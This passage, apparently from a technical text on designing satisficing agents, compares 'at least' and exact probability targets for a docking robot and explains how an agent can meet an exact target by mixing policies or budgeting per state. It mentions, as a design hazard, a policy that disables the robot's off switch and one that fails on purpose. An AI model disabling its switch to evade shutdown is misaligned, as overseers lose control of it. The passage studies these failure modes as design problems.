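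A requirement to dock with probability at least 0.9 also permits the policy that disables the robot's switch and reaches 0.99, so the designer needs a further rule for choosing among the acceptable policies, such as preferring the one with the fewest side effects. A requirement of exactly 0.9 excludes that policy, but a robot that would dock with probability 0.93 by behaving normally would then have to fail on purpose in some runs.

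An agent can achieve any exact probability of the event between the lowest and the highest possible. It can toss a suitably weighted coin to choose between the two extreme policies. It can also update its target at each step, like the risk budget in a shield. Each possible next state gets its own target, within the range achievable from there, and the average of these targets equals the current one. An agent whose target is already within reach gains nothing from raising the probability further, however easy that would be.
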